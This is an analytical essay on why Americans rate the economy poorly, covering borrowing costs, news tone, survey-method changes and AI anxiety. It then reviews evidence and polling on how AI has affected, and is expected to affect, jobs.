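House prices had risen by more than 50% since the start of the pandemic and mortgage rates had roughly doubled, so the interest on a new mortgage for an average house was about three times what it was at the end of 2019. In *The True Cost of Living*, Summers, Bolhuis and Cramer (2024) rebuilt the pre-1983 price index and added interest on car loans and other personal debt. On this basis, inflation peaked at 18% in 2022, compared with an official 9% (Mason, *At Barron's*). Accounting for these costs closed more than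 two-thirds of the shortfall for 2023, while allowing for grocery and petrol prices barely changed it.

Across countries, sentiment generally fell furthest below predictions where borrowing costs had risen most, and the United States did not stand out from other Western democracies. This is some of the best evidence against explanations specific to the United States, including party loyalty.

Econlib's *Should inflation measures include borrowing costs* reasonably questions whether interest belongs in a consumer price index. The answer matters little here because Summers and colleagues don't want the Bureau to put interest back, and people can resent a cost whether or not statisticians count it as inflation.

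A more serious difficulty is that most people aren't taking out a new mortgage. The threefold increase applies to new borrowers, while the total interest households paid grew by about 30% in 2023. Many owners still have cheap fixed-rate loans, so borrowing costs could lower their view of the economy only if they care about other people's chances of buying a house or feel unable to move.

The borrowing-cost explanation also fits the years after 2023 less well. The rebuilt index measures how fast borrowing costs are rising, so a mortgage rate that goes from 3% to 7% and stays there adds to inflation only for a while. Yet the Michigan index reached its record low, 44.8, in May 2026. Borrowing costs could explain that only if people kept resenting high interest rates after they stopped rising, as they do with high prices. Krugman thinks borrowing costs are part of the explanation but not enough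 to make sentiment worse than it was during the stagflation of the 1970s.

### The tone of the news

People see their own finances directly but learn about the national economy largely from the news. If coverage becomes gloomier, national assessments should fall while personal ones stay the same. This explanation fits the pattern of the perception gap most naturally.

Harris and Sojourner (2024), in *Is the economic news becoming more negative*, estimated how the tone of economic coverage had historically followed economic conditions. They found that since 2018 coverage had been more negative than conditions justified, and much more so since 2021. The earlier date is a problem for the theory that negative news explains the gap, because 57% of Americans still rated the economy well in January 2020, after about two years of unduly negative coverage.

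Including news tone also improved Morris's predictions of sentiment, but actual sentiment still fell well below them in 2025 and 2026. He then tested whether people who complain about prices are just repeating what they hear in the news. News tone and complaints about prices had a correlation of −0.37, so tone accounts for about 14% of the variation in complaints (0.37 squared). The variation that tone didn't explain still predicted sentiment well. In recent years, news tone had returned to roughly neutral, while complaints stayed near their peak.

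Morris also asked 1,567 people in October 2025 how closely they followed political news. Among those who followed it least, 41% named prices as the country's most important problem, compared with 25% of those who followed it most. He takes this as evidence against the news theory, but people who follow politics closely know of more problems they could name, and someone who names another problem may still think the economy is terrible.

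The Chicago Fed's economists compared the Michigan index with daily measures of the tone of news and of social media posts about the economy. Starting in about 2024, both measures diverged sharply from the Michigan index, and they have since tracked the Conference Board's less gloomy index more closely. Neither showed a matching slump in the past two years, so worsening media tone doesn't explain why the Michigan index fell so low. The fall in people's ratings of their local economy also counts against the news explanation.

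### The Michigan survey's move online

Between April and July 2024, the University of Michigan replaced telephone interviews with web questionnaires in its consumer survey. People often give less positive answers online than to an interviewer, so the switch could lower the consumer sentiment index even if people felt the same about the economy.

The economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi studied the University of Michigan's switch to online surveys by comparing its index with Morning Consult's, which had been online all along. A real change in mood should have shown up in both, but only Michigan's index dropped. They estimated that the switch had lowered it by 8.9 points, as Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024) reports. The university's own estimate was 6.6 points, according to Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024).

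The university decided not to adjust the index. In the University of Michigan's *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024), the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, cites seven years in which it ran telephone and web surveys side by side and found a correlation of 0.97 between the results. But a correlation shows only that two series rise and fall together. It would be 1 even if web answers were always nine points lower than telephone answers. Hsu's evidence therefore supports comparing one month with the next, but it does not support comparing 2026 with 2019.

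Estimates of the error have since grown. Leer (2026), in *Why Michigan Is Wrong*, put the difference between the Michigan and Morning Consult indexes at 22 points in January 2026, although both surveys ask the same questions. Leer is chief economist at Morning Consult, which sells a rival product. The Chicago Fed estimated a larger gap, 25 to 30 points, by comparing Michigan's index with several other measures. This provides little independent confirmation, because Morning Consult's data account for 93% of the variation in the Chicago Fed's composite. If Morning Consult's panel has drifted towards optimism, both estimates are too high.

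The Chicago Fed's economists doubt that web interviewing alone is the cause, because nearly all the other surveys are online too. They suspect the new method interacts with the topics Michigan covers, which are more about prices, while the Conference Board asks more about jobs.

The change in survey method cannot explain the original fall in sentiment, which came years earlier. Econbrowser found that even in mid-2024 the change may have accounted for less than half of the shortfall. The change also could not have affected the Pew and Federal Reserve surveys, whose national ratings are far below 2019 levels too. In December 2026, Econbrowser still described sentiment as fairly low after applying Cummings and Tedeschi's correction.

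### Hardship that averages hide

Some people argue that the public is right and the statistics are too broad. Average wealth rises with the stock market, for example, but the gains go mainly to people with large holdings. Hsu's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that people with large holdings are much more optimistic than those with little or no stock.

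The SIEPR brief reports that the hourly wages of low- and middle-paid workers grew far faster than grocery prices before the pandemic but only slightly faster afterwards, when electricity prices rose nearly twice as fast as wages. Household incomes at the bottom, middle and top kept growing at about the same pace in dollars, but inflation was higher, so their buying power grew much more slowly.

This accounts for disappointment better than for distress, which has hardly grown since 2019. A family that was getting ahead in 2019 and is now standing still may describe itself as "doing okay" both times. The Federal Reserve's question would not detect the change, even though the family would have good reason to think the economy had got worse.

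### Worry about AI

People were in high spirits during the technology boom of the late 1990s, but not during the AI boom. Krugman argues in *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?* (2026) that AI is causing widespread anxiety even as it adds to economic growth. If so, fear of AI could lower people's assessments of the national economy before AI puts many of them out of work.

In January 2026, sentiment among Americans making more than $100,000 was down more than 10% from the end of 2025, according to Morning Consult data in Axios' *It's a feel-bad job market for high-earning professionals* (2026). Six earlier drops of this kind since 2018 had followed a falling stock market, but Leer attributed this one to the job market. Amazon was cutting 16,000 corporate jobs at the time.

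The link to AI is an interpretation, however. Axios also attributes slow professional hiring to higher interest rates, over-hiring during the boom and government cutbacks. The slump may also have been brief. In Leer's figures for all adults, the index fell from about 99.5 in late December to 93.7, then recovered to 96 before the end of January, with gains at all income levels in the last full week.

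The Michigan survey gives more direct evidence because it records what people bring up themselves. In July 2026 about 13% of consumers mentioned AI, Hsu told the University of Michigan, up from virtually nobody a year earlier. Some expected it to help the economy and their investments. Others worried about lost jobs, young people's chances of finding work, energy use or data centres near their homes. By November, Hsu was reporting "growing anxiety over a possible AI bubble", according to Ehsan, though without a figure for how many people shared it. Sentiment fell by 5% that month among the largest stockholders and rose among less wealthy households, so some of the worry about AI is evidently about shares.

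AI cannot be the main cause of low ratings, because the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and consumers hardly mentioned AI until 2025 or later. AI could still have contributed to the past year's decline.

Kevin Werner, who writes the blog Kevin on the Margin, tried to test statistically whether anxiety about AI was lowering sentiment in *Is AI Anxiety Causing the Vibecession?* (2026). Werner noticed that respondents to the Michigan survey gave a surprisingly high average chance of losing their jobs within five years, given how low unemployment was. If AI was behind that fear, adding the fear to a model of sentiment should shrink the shortfall. Werner concluded that the data did not support the theory, and published the negative result so that it would be on record.

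This negative result is useful, but the test was narrow. The survey question covers losing a job for any reason, and it asks about the respondent's own job, while most of the worry about AI seems to concern other people's. Workers answering a Philadelphia Fed survey (2026) tended to deny that AI was directly affecting their own jobs or careers but to agree that it was affecting the job market as a whole. Fear about the wider job market could lower people's assessments of the national economy without affecting Werner's variable.

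### How much of the gap is a mistake

The part of the gap caused by survey methods is the easiest to estimate. Web interviewing lowered the Michigan index by about 7 to 9 points in 2024, and possibly by much more since. The wording of the Federal Reserve's questions probably also makes its perception gap larger but contributes little to the gap's growth.

Much of the rest looks like reasonable judgement. A homeowner with a secure job and a 3% mortgage may call the economy poor because younger colleagues can't afford a house. That judgement is sound even though nothing bad has happened to the homeowner. The same is true for someone whose raises have covered higher grocery bills but who knows that other people's have not. The evidence on prices and borrowing costs suggests that such judgements account for more of the gap than error does, although the models can't separate them from people's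 own losses.

Some public beliefs about the economy are false. Brookings' *Why are Americans so displeased with the economy?* cites a survey in which Americans got the direction of real wages, wealth and poverty wrong. If people rate the economy poorly because they think prices have risen faster than pay, in a year when pay has risen faster, they are mistaken, and negative news may be why. But if they do so because they expect AI to eliminate jobs, they are making a forecast, which today's employment figures can't show to be wrong.

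## What AI has done to jobs and incomes so far, and how much of it people can see

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate edged down because people left the workforce, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3% over twelve months while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

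Layoffs and hiring are both rare. In *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, Brown and Rothschild (2026) reported in October that weekly filings for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which has seldom happened since the 1960s. Yet Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of losing theirs at only 46%, close to the lowest on record. A job market like this can widen the gap between how people judge the economy and what they experience themselves, because most workers are secure but people looking for work are having a hard time.

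Whether AI has contributed to the weak hiring is a question of *attribution*, which means identifying the cause of an economic change. Researchers usually compare occupations by their *AI exposure*, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. Customer service staff and software developers score high, while lorry drivers and nursing assistants score low. If AI is reducing the number of jobs, the high-scoring occupations should be doing worse than the low-scoring ones.

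### The national figures

*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, a Brookings study done with the Budget Lab at Yale University, tracked the mix of US occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI stayed steady, and so did the exposure of unemployed people. The researchers say their method would detect a major disruption to the job market but might miss a small one.

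Their data ended in mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, but later results are similar. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). SIEPR's July 2026 review, *What is really happening to jobs?*, reports that unemployment has risen slightly less since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

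### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment for some workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and since updated, uses data from ADP, a payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the most exposed groups had grown as fast as in the others, it would be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is about 19% (89 / 110 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

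The 19% is a gap between the more and less exposed groups, not a count of lost jobs. If a graduate who would have become a programmer trains as a nurse instead, the gap widens because a worker has moved from one group to the other, but the number of people in work stays the same. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, although employment grew in every older age group.

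Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them. This is good evidence that AI is a cause, because there is no obvious reason why high interest rates or remote work would particularly affect those occupations.

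Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may therefore be hurting graduates. But AI may be hurting them because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the fall. They also find a weaker pattern in national surveys than in the ADP data, so 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

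The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the fall in hiring in 2022, when it could do far less. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added further controls in an earlier update, the decline in entry-level employment did not become notable until 2024, so AI could still explain the later decline.

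In the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa looked for the same pattern in job advertisements. Advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the fall began before 2022 and levelled off after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior posts fell no faster than those for senior ones. They conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but isn't the main cause.

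This is hard to reconcile with a payroll gap that affects only the young and keeps widening. Part of the explanation may be that advertisements don't always lead to the hires they describe. An employer can advertise a junior post and give it to a 30-year-old, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they are less intent on filling.

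Newer evidence links slower growth in job advertisements to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines 34.8 million job advertisements from American public companies with data on how much people use AI models. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine months. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no such effect once exposure to agents was accounted for, which may be why studies of the years when people mainly used chatbots found so little effect.

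The weak point is Tsyvinski's measure of exposure, which is how closely a company's share price moves with weekly use of agents. This captures investors' guesses about which companies agents will affect. The measure agrees with what companies report about using AI in their filings and earnings calls, but a company could still be cutting back on hiring for some other reason that investors associate with AI.

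### Employers that adopted AI

Researchers in Denmark can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours, so they can see whether the employers who stopped hiring were the ones using AI, which comparisons between occupations can't show. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the tools arrived. By December 2024, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. Even daily users had no measurable gain in pay.

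Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots than at those that didn't. This seriously weakens the case that chatbots caused the early part of the American decline.

A later working paper from Denmark's central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), did find an effect. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its existing trend. Adopters fell further below trend than other firms did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. Only firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff were affected, and they shrank by hiring less rather than by laying people off. Wages did not change. These firms employ too few people to noticeably change national employment, and adoption explains only about a quarter of the job losses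 in Denmark's AI-exposed industries.

The two Danish results may be compatible. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop at the end of 2024, and much of the later gap opened in 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard also studied workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, while Bonin and colleagues studied firms that reported using AI of any kind.

Firms in both studies chose whether to adopt AI, so neither study is an experiment. A firm may adopt AI because it expects to grow or because it needs to save money. SIEPR's review cites an American study in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the effect of higher productivity across a whole firm from the effect of changes in particular workers' tasks. Together, these effects can leave a firm needing more of some kinds of worker and fewer of others.

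The evidence on pay is more consistent and shows little sign of any effect so far. The main exception is a small group of Danish chatbot users who changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but people often change occupation for higher pay, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

### Layoffs, and the reasons companies give

Announced layoffs are the part of AI's effect that gets into the news. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. J News Network (2026), in *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, gives 6.9 million unemployed at a rate of 4.0%, which implies a workforce of about 172 million people, of whom about 166 million have jobs. The layoffs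 companies blamed on AI over those three and a half years therefore equal roughly one for every 800 workers.

The count covers only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the monthly average of the layoff count. Its economists think the effect has become more visible recently. In August they still described it as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

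The count may also include layoffs that AI did not cause. According to SIEPR's review, some companies seem to be undoing pandemic over-hiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI. Executives would presumably rather tell shareholders that they are adopting new technology than that they hired too many people.

The monthly figures give more reason for doubt. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The drop was too large and too fast to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace people. A few very large announcements could explain it, or companies may have changed which explanation they prefer. Over 2026 as a whole, they have now cited market and economic conditions more often than AI.

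Andy Challenger of the same firm argued in April that the money for these jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is doing the work. If a company lays off a designer to help pay for computing, she has in one sense lost her job to AI, even though no AI system does what she did. Neither "AI took my job" nor "AI was just an excuse" describes her case very well.

Data on unemployment benefit claims don't depend on what employers say, because workers report their own occupations and researchers work out how exposed those occupations are to AI. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Those occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, an increase that was not statistically significant. In the California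 Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the latest figures, for October, were slightly lower than September's.

Some groups did worse. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2023 peak probably had more to do with technology companies laying off people they had hired during the pandemic than with AI. It is harder to explain why claims have stayed high since.

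Hyman and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect AI layoffs. At six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" cuts, unemployment claims from staff, normally about 100 a week, rose sharply in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the workers affected filed within ten weeks. A wave of AI layoffs in California would therefore almost certainly have appeared in the data. The data would miss a fall in hiring, because people can't claim for a job they never had, and many young workers haven't worked long enough to qualify.

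Layoffs can do lasting harm even when few people lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over affected most. So AI may be making it harder for older people to find work after a layoff, as well as for young people to get a first job.

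### Why people rarely notice

Construction workers may be the people who can most easily see that AI has affected their work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. An electrician wiring a data centre knows that the job exists because of AI, though it will end when the building is finished.

A job that an employer decides not to create leaves almost no trace. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, looked for signs of such jobs in economics, where assistants do the data cleaning and coding that AI now does well. He had no record of who was hired, so he used AI to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. If the fall reflects less hiring, some students missed out on a job without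 being able to know it. Wallsten can't be sure that it does, because customs about whom to thank may have changed, and because the decline doesn't match where authors say they used AI, except in one small series of methods papers.

The gains are hard to notice for a different reason: they come in small amounts and get absorbed. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. If AI saves a worker half an hour in a 40-hour week and her employer passes on the full value as higher pay, her pay goes up by 1.25%, at a time when the average American's went up by 3% and prices by 3.7%. She would be unlikely to pick out the part that came from AI. Lower prices are no easier to spot. If AI cuts an insurer's costs and premiums rise by 4% instead of 5%, customers see only the increase.

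Most people who lose a job have only their employer's explanation as evidence of the cause. An employer may say that AI is replacing a worker when the real problem is falling sales, or say only that a contract won't be renewed when AI is the reason. A survey can establish that people lost their jobs, but their answers about AI mostly repeat what somebody told them.

### If AI removed one job in a hundred

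In a hypothetical town with 10,000 jobs, 2,000 people leave theirs in a normal year, and employers hire 2,000 replacements. If employers hire only 1,900 one year because of AI, the town loses 1% of its jobs without any layoffs.

Suppose 2,200 people look for work that year. Normally 200 of them would fail to find it, and now 300 do. All 300 know they are out of work, but unless an employer tells them, none knows whether they are one of the 200 who would have failed anyway or one of the 100 who would have had a job without AI. If employers told one in ten of those 100, ten people would know, in a town with 10,000 jobs. A poll of 1,000 of the town's workers and jobseekers would include about one of them.

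Other people would see part of what happened. The managers who left the posts unfilled, perhaps 100 people or 1% of the town's workers, would know why they did it. If each missing recruit would have joined a team of nine, another 900 people would know that a colleague had left and nobody had replaced her, but that happens for many reasons. If employers had cut the same 100 jobs through layoffs, 100 people would know they had lost their jobs, and most would have heard a reason, true or not.

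In the United States, 1% of jobs is about 1.66 million, eight times Goldman's count of layoffs. If everyone who missed out on those jobs kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.0%. Statisticians would certainly notice the rise, but not its cause. The rate would rise by less if many of those people stayed in education or gave up looking.

One per cent is close to the highest figure the payroll study could support. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations at the start. The 21-point gap in growth between exposed and less exposed occupations comes to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2% of all jobs. This assumes that AI caused the whole gap and that nobody who missed out found other work, and neither is likely.

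A loss of that size would still be easy to notice if it fell on one age group. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 normally hold 800 of the town's jobs and would have filled all 100 of the missing posts, so that one in eight of their jobs is gone. Parents, teachers and older colleagues whose own jobs were as secure as ever would see them struggling to find work. These older people could truthfully tell a pollster that they were doing fine and that the job market was bad, but they could only guess whether AI was the reason.

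## What people expect AI to do to their own job and to the country's jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers aren't worried about losing their own. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 70% thought that advances in AI would probably lead to fewer job opportunities, and 7% expected more. Among the 800 who were employed, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, while 48% were not concerned at all.

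Other pollsters get similar results. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expect fewer US jobs within ten years. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reported Gallup data showing that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. That question covers all technology, so the share worried about AI in particular may be lower.

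Fear for people's own jobs is rising roughly as fast as fear for the country's. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026, and the share of workers concerned about their own job rose by 9. Gallup's latest figures show one-year increases of 6 and 7 points, respectively. Views of the economy in general followed a different pattern, with national assessments falling steeply after 2019 while personal ones barely moved. The increase in personal concern about AI is recent. The share of workers concerned about their own job was 24% in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and 21% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

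Expectations have worsened most among young adults, whose job prospects have also worsened most. In Gallup's survey, the share of people under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose 13 percentage points in a year, to 75%. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported a similar rise in Pew Research Center's data, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Young people may be noticing for themselves how few employers are hiring, and they may also be reading about it in the news. The polls can't separate the two effects.

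### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Quinnipiac asks all adults, including retired people, whether the number of jobs in the country will rise or fall. It asks only workers about their own jobs, and it asks how concerned they are rather than what they expect to happen. The 40-point gap between 70% and 30% therefore doesn't measure how much safer people think their own jobs are than everyone else's.

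In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked adults the same question about AI's effect on society and on themselves, with the same answer options. In February 2026, 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. 16% expected a positive effect on society, and 23% expected one on themselves. The question covers AI's effects in general, including those on jobs, so it can't replace Quinnipiac's. But the 9-point difference in negative answers suggests that matched questions about jobs would also show a gap well below 40 points.

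In a Fox News poll in April, 1,001 registered voters said whether AI mostly helps or hurts various things, and their answers depended a lot on the subject (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The last column is the share who said AI helps minus the share who said it hurts.

| What AI affects | Hurts (%) | Helps (%) | No difference (%) | Net (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
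| The voter's own personal life | 30 | 26 | 43 | −4 |
| People's daily lives | 38 | 33 | 28 | −5 |
| The national economy | 42 | 27 | 30 | −15 |
| US job creation | 56 | 21 | 21 | −35 |

Voters were almost equally negative about their own lives and other people's. They became much more negative only when asked about the economy, and then about jobs. The gap between "own personal life" and "US job creation" was 31 points, but only 1 point of it came from moving from oneself to other people.

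These voters thought AI affected them less than it affected others, since 43% saw no difference to their own lives and 28% saw none to people's daily lives. They were less likely to say that it helped them than that it helped others, but also less likely to say that it hurt them. They seem to have seen themselves as unaffected more than as better off. By contrast, more of the Pew Research Center respondents expected good effects on their own lives than on society.

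Americans also distinguish growth from jobs. In October 2026 the polling company CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults online about AI for a new index that it produces with Axios. Those who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points, but on whether it would create more jobs, negative answers led by 30.4 points. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, interprets this as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals. That seems wrong, because growth and the number of jobs are both national matters. The two views are also compatible, since a company that uses AI to produce more with the same staff adds to growth without adding a job.

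Questions about AI's effect on "the economy" are hard to interpret. Voters in Fox's poll thought AI was hurting the national economy, while CivicScience's respondents expected it to raise growth. The polls had different samples and dates, but the answers may also differ because many people wouldn't call an economy good if it grew without hiring.

### Why both answers can be right

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said of the March poll that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that they are fooling themselves.

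Suppose AI is going to eliminate 10% of jobs through layoffs, and everyone knows this but nobody can tell whose jobs will go. All workers would tell a pollster that AI will lead to fewer jobs, but none would say they expect to lose their own, because each has a 90% chance of keeping it. The two answers would differ by 100 percentage points even though nobody had made a mistake.

The risk could also fall on only some workers. If AI threatens three workers in ten, and each of them has a one-in-three chance of losing their job, 10% of jobs would be lost. Everyone would be right to expect fewer jobs, but only 30% of workers would have good reason to be concerned about their own. Those figures are not far from Quinnipiac's.

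If employers cut jobs only by not replacing people who leave, the number of jobs falls but no current worker loses their job. Similarly, a 60-year-old who will leave her job in five years can expect AI to remove half of all jobs over the next 20 years without worrying about her own.

A proper test needs numbers instead of directions. *Own-job risk* is a worker's estimate of the chance that AI will cost them their job. Call the true chance for each worker p, and number the workers from 1 to N. Then:

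Expected share of workers who lose their job = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

The right-hand side is the average of everyone's chances. If 1,000 workers each have a 10% chance of losing their jobs, about 100 will lose them, and the same is true if 200 workers have a 50% chance and the other 800 have none. So if workers judge their own risk correctly on average, the average risk they report for their own jobs should match the share who later lose them, however unevenly the losses are spread.

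Researchers can compare workers' average estimate of their own risk of losing their job with the share of all workers they expect to lose their jobs. If workers put their own risk at 5% on average but expect 20% of all workers to lose their jobs, they think they are safer than other people, and they can't all be right. Researchers can also compare the average estimate with the share of workers who actually lose their jobs, to see whether people overestimate or underestimate their risk.

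The usual polls can't be used to compare the risk people see to their own jobs with the national losses they expect, because someone who expects AI to remove 1% of jobs and someone who expects it to remove 50% both answer "fewer". But one group of economists has asked American workers to give the risk to their own jobs as a percentage, which can be compared, at least roughly, with actual losses.

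### How likely workers think it is

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked respondents for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used AI at work, and 18% among those who didn't.

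The 20% is based on far fewer than 25,146 people. The researchers didn't ask the question in the December 2024 wave, and in the next four waves they asked only people who used AI at work. They asked both users and non-users only in March 2026, so the figures for non-users and for all workers come from that wave alone, which had about 4,200 people if the waves were of equal size. If the 25% for users includes answers from 2025, the gap between it and the 18% for non-users may partly reflect change over time. The survey also ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI, so all the non-users had at least heard of it.

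Workers' estimates are also sharply split, which the average doesn't show. Among non-users, 53% put their risk below 5%, compared with 40% of users. If about 36% of workers use AI at work, close to what Hartley and colleagues found for late 2025, then 48% of all workers put their risk below 5%. In the same month, 48% of workers told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all. The exact match is partly luck, but about half of workers felt safe in both surveys, even though the questions were very different.

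If the workers who answered below 5% average 2%, the other 52% must average about 37% for the overall average to be 20%. Some of them probably think their job is in serious danger. Others may answer "50%" to mean that they have no idea, which would raise the average without showing much about what they expect.

Workers' estimates of their overall risk of job loss also suggest that the answers are too high. A 20% risk over two years is equivalent to about 10.6% a year, because an 89.4% chance of keeping a job each year gives an 80% chance of keeping it for two (0.894² ≈ 0.80). Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers put their average chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13%. Elsewhere in the paper they give a range of 16–18%. AI would then account for about 60% to 80% of the risk workers perceive, leaving little for recessions, failing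 companies and bad managers. More likely, workers give a higher number when a question names a frightening cause.

### Whether the losses have happened

If 20% of American workers lost their jobs to AI within two years of the March 2026 survey, that would be about 33 million people. Almost all of those losses would still be to come, even if AI layoffs so far were ten times Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000. AI would have to put about 2 million people out of work every month from now on. That is almost as many as lose a job each month for any reason, based on the 16% annual rate that Hartley and colleagues cite.

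Workers' average estimate of the risk to their own jobs looks much too high, and would mean catastrophic job losses if it were accurate. It could in principle still prove right, because the two years aren't over and AI is improving quickly. The polls seem to suggest the opposite, that workers are complacent, because 70% expect fewer jobs while 30% are concerned about their own.

Hartley and colleagues also tested formally whether AI had cost people jobs. They scored each occupation's AI exposure by the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time, then looked at whether job advertisements and job losses changed more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Their model for an occupation *o* in month *t* is:

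outcome = α_o + δ_t + β × (exposure_o × after_t) + error

The term α_o is the occupation's usual level, so programmers and cooks can start at different levels. δ_t covers whatever affected all occupations that month, such as a rise in interest rates. "After" is 0 before December 2022 and 1 from then on. The main estimate, β, measures how much more the outcome changed in occupations with greater exposure. It measures AI's effect only if exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the evidence on interest rates and pandemic over-hiring gives some reason to doubt that.

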